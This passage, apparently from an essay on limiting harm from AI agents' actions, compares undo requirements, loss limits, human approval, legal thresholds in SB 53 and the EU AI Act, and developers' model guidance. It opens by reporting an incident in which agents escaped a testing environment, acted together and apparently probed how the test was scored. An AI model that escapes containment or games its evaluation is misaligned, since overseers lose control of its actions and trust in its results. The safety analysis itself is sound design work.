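The damage limit failed first in the Hugging Face incident. The testing environment was supposed to contain the effects of every decision, and once the agents were out, no known ρ applied to them. Their errors were also far from independent, because the agents were working together. Correction was slow too, as OpenAI didn't trace the attack until four days after the victim announced it. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked. This is uncomfortably close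 to AI systems interfering with the process that is supposed to correct them, which Christiano's assumption rules out.

### Size and permanence in current rules

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. It covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage doesn't have to be permanent, so damage on that scale to a factory district would count even if the owners later rebuilt it. But the harm has to come from a single incident, which excludes the kind of disaster Christiano describes, made up of thousands of tiny harms.

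The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident to include disruption to critical infrastructure that is "serious and irreversible", whereas the Rio Declaration called for precautions against damage that was either serious or irreversible. Taken literally, the Act's wording would exclude a regional blackout that engineers fully repaired by the next morning, however much damage it had caused. The Act partly makes up for this because its definition also covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, which need not be irreversible.

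The Medicare breach, as OpenAI describes it, would meet neither California's threshold nor the EU's test for infrastructure. Both are meant for much larger harms, so they are little help in deciding what an office assistant should be allowed to do.

Developers' rules for their models also apply to ordinary work. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, treats the severity of a harm, its reversibility and the number of people affected as separate considerations. It also advises Claude to be especially cautious about destructive actions, because asking a person is usually most worthwhile just before one. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, asks for particular care with irreversible side effects. Such guidance is more flexible than a fixed threshold, but the model has to recognise which actions are destructive or irreversible. If it fails to recognise one, it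 won't pause, just as Atomix didn't hold back a mislabelled email.

### Choosing between undo and a loss limit

Requiring undo for every action would forbid only 0.8 per cent of the actions in the Anthropic figures, or one in 125. But if a typical task takes 125 actions and ends with one that can't be undone, such as an email or a payment, the rule would prevent the task from being finished.

Asking a person to approve those actions is more practical. At 30 seconds each, approving 8,000 irreversible actions would take about 67 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for all one million. With fewer requests, the reviewer might also pay more attention to each one. But the reviewer wouldn't be asked about the hospital shutdown, because it counts as reversible.

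A loss limit would catch it, but such limits are hard to set for harms like a leaked medical record. Still, developers can often set a useful limit without estimating how bad the harm would be. For example, if a task would delete more than a set number of files, Cordon cancels it before it deletes any of the real ones. Developers can choose that number without knowing what the files are worth, because a routine clean-up shouldn't delete thousands of files.

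An agent that can undo its actions may still need to estimate harm to decide when to undo them. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes scoring actions by how reversible they are, describes an earlier system called STRATUS. STRATUS records its actions and can reverse them, but it decides whether to do so using a score for how severe the situation is. If that score left out cancelled operations, for example, STRATUS might not reverse a change that was causing them.

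The clinic could use both methods for its assistant. The assistant could freely edit and delete files that had a tested backup, as long as losing access to them for a few hours would do little harm. Emails with patient data would wait until a staff member had checked the recipients, and the five-an-hour limit would apply even after approval. Someone would also check a log of the assistant's actions every day, and the assistant would be unable to edit that log. If the staff member approved the wrong list, up to five strangers an hour would still receive the record until somebody noticed.
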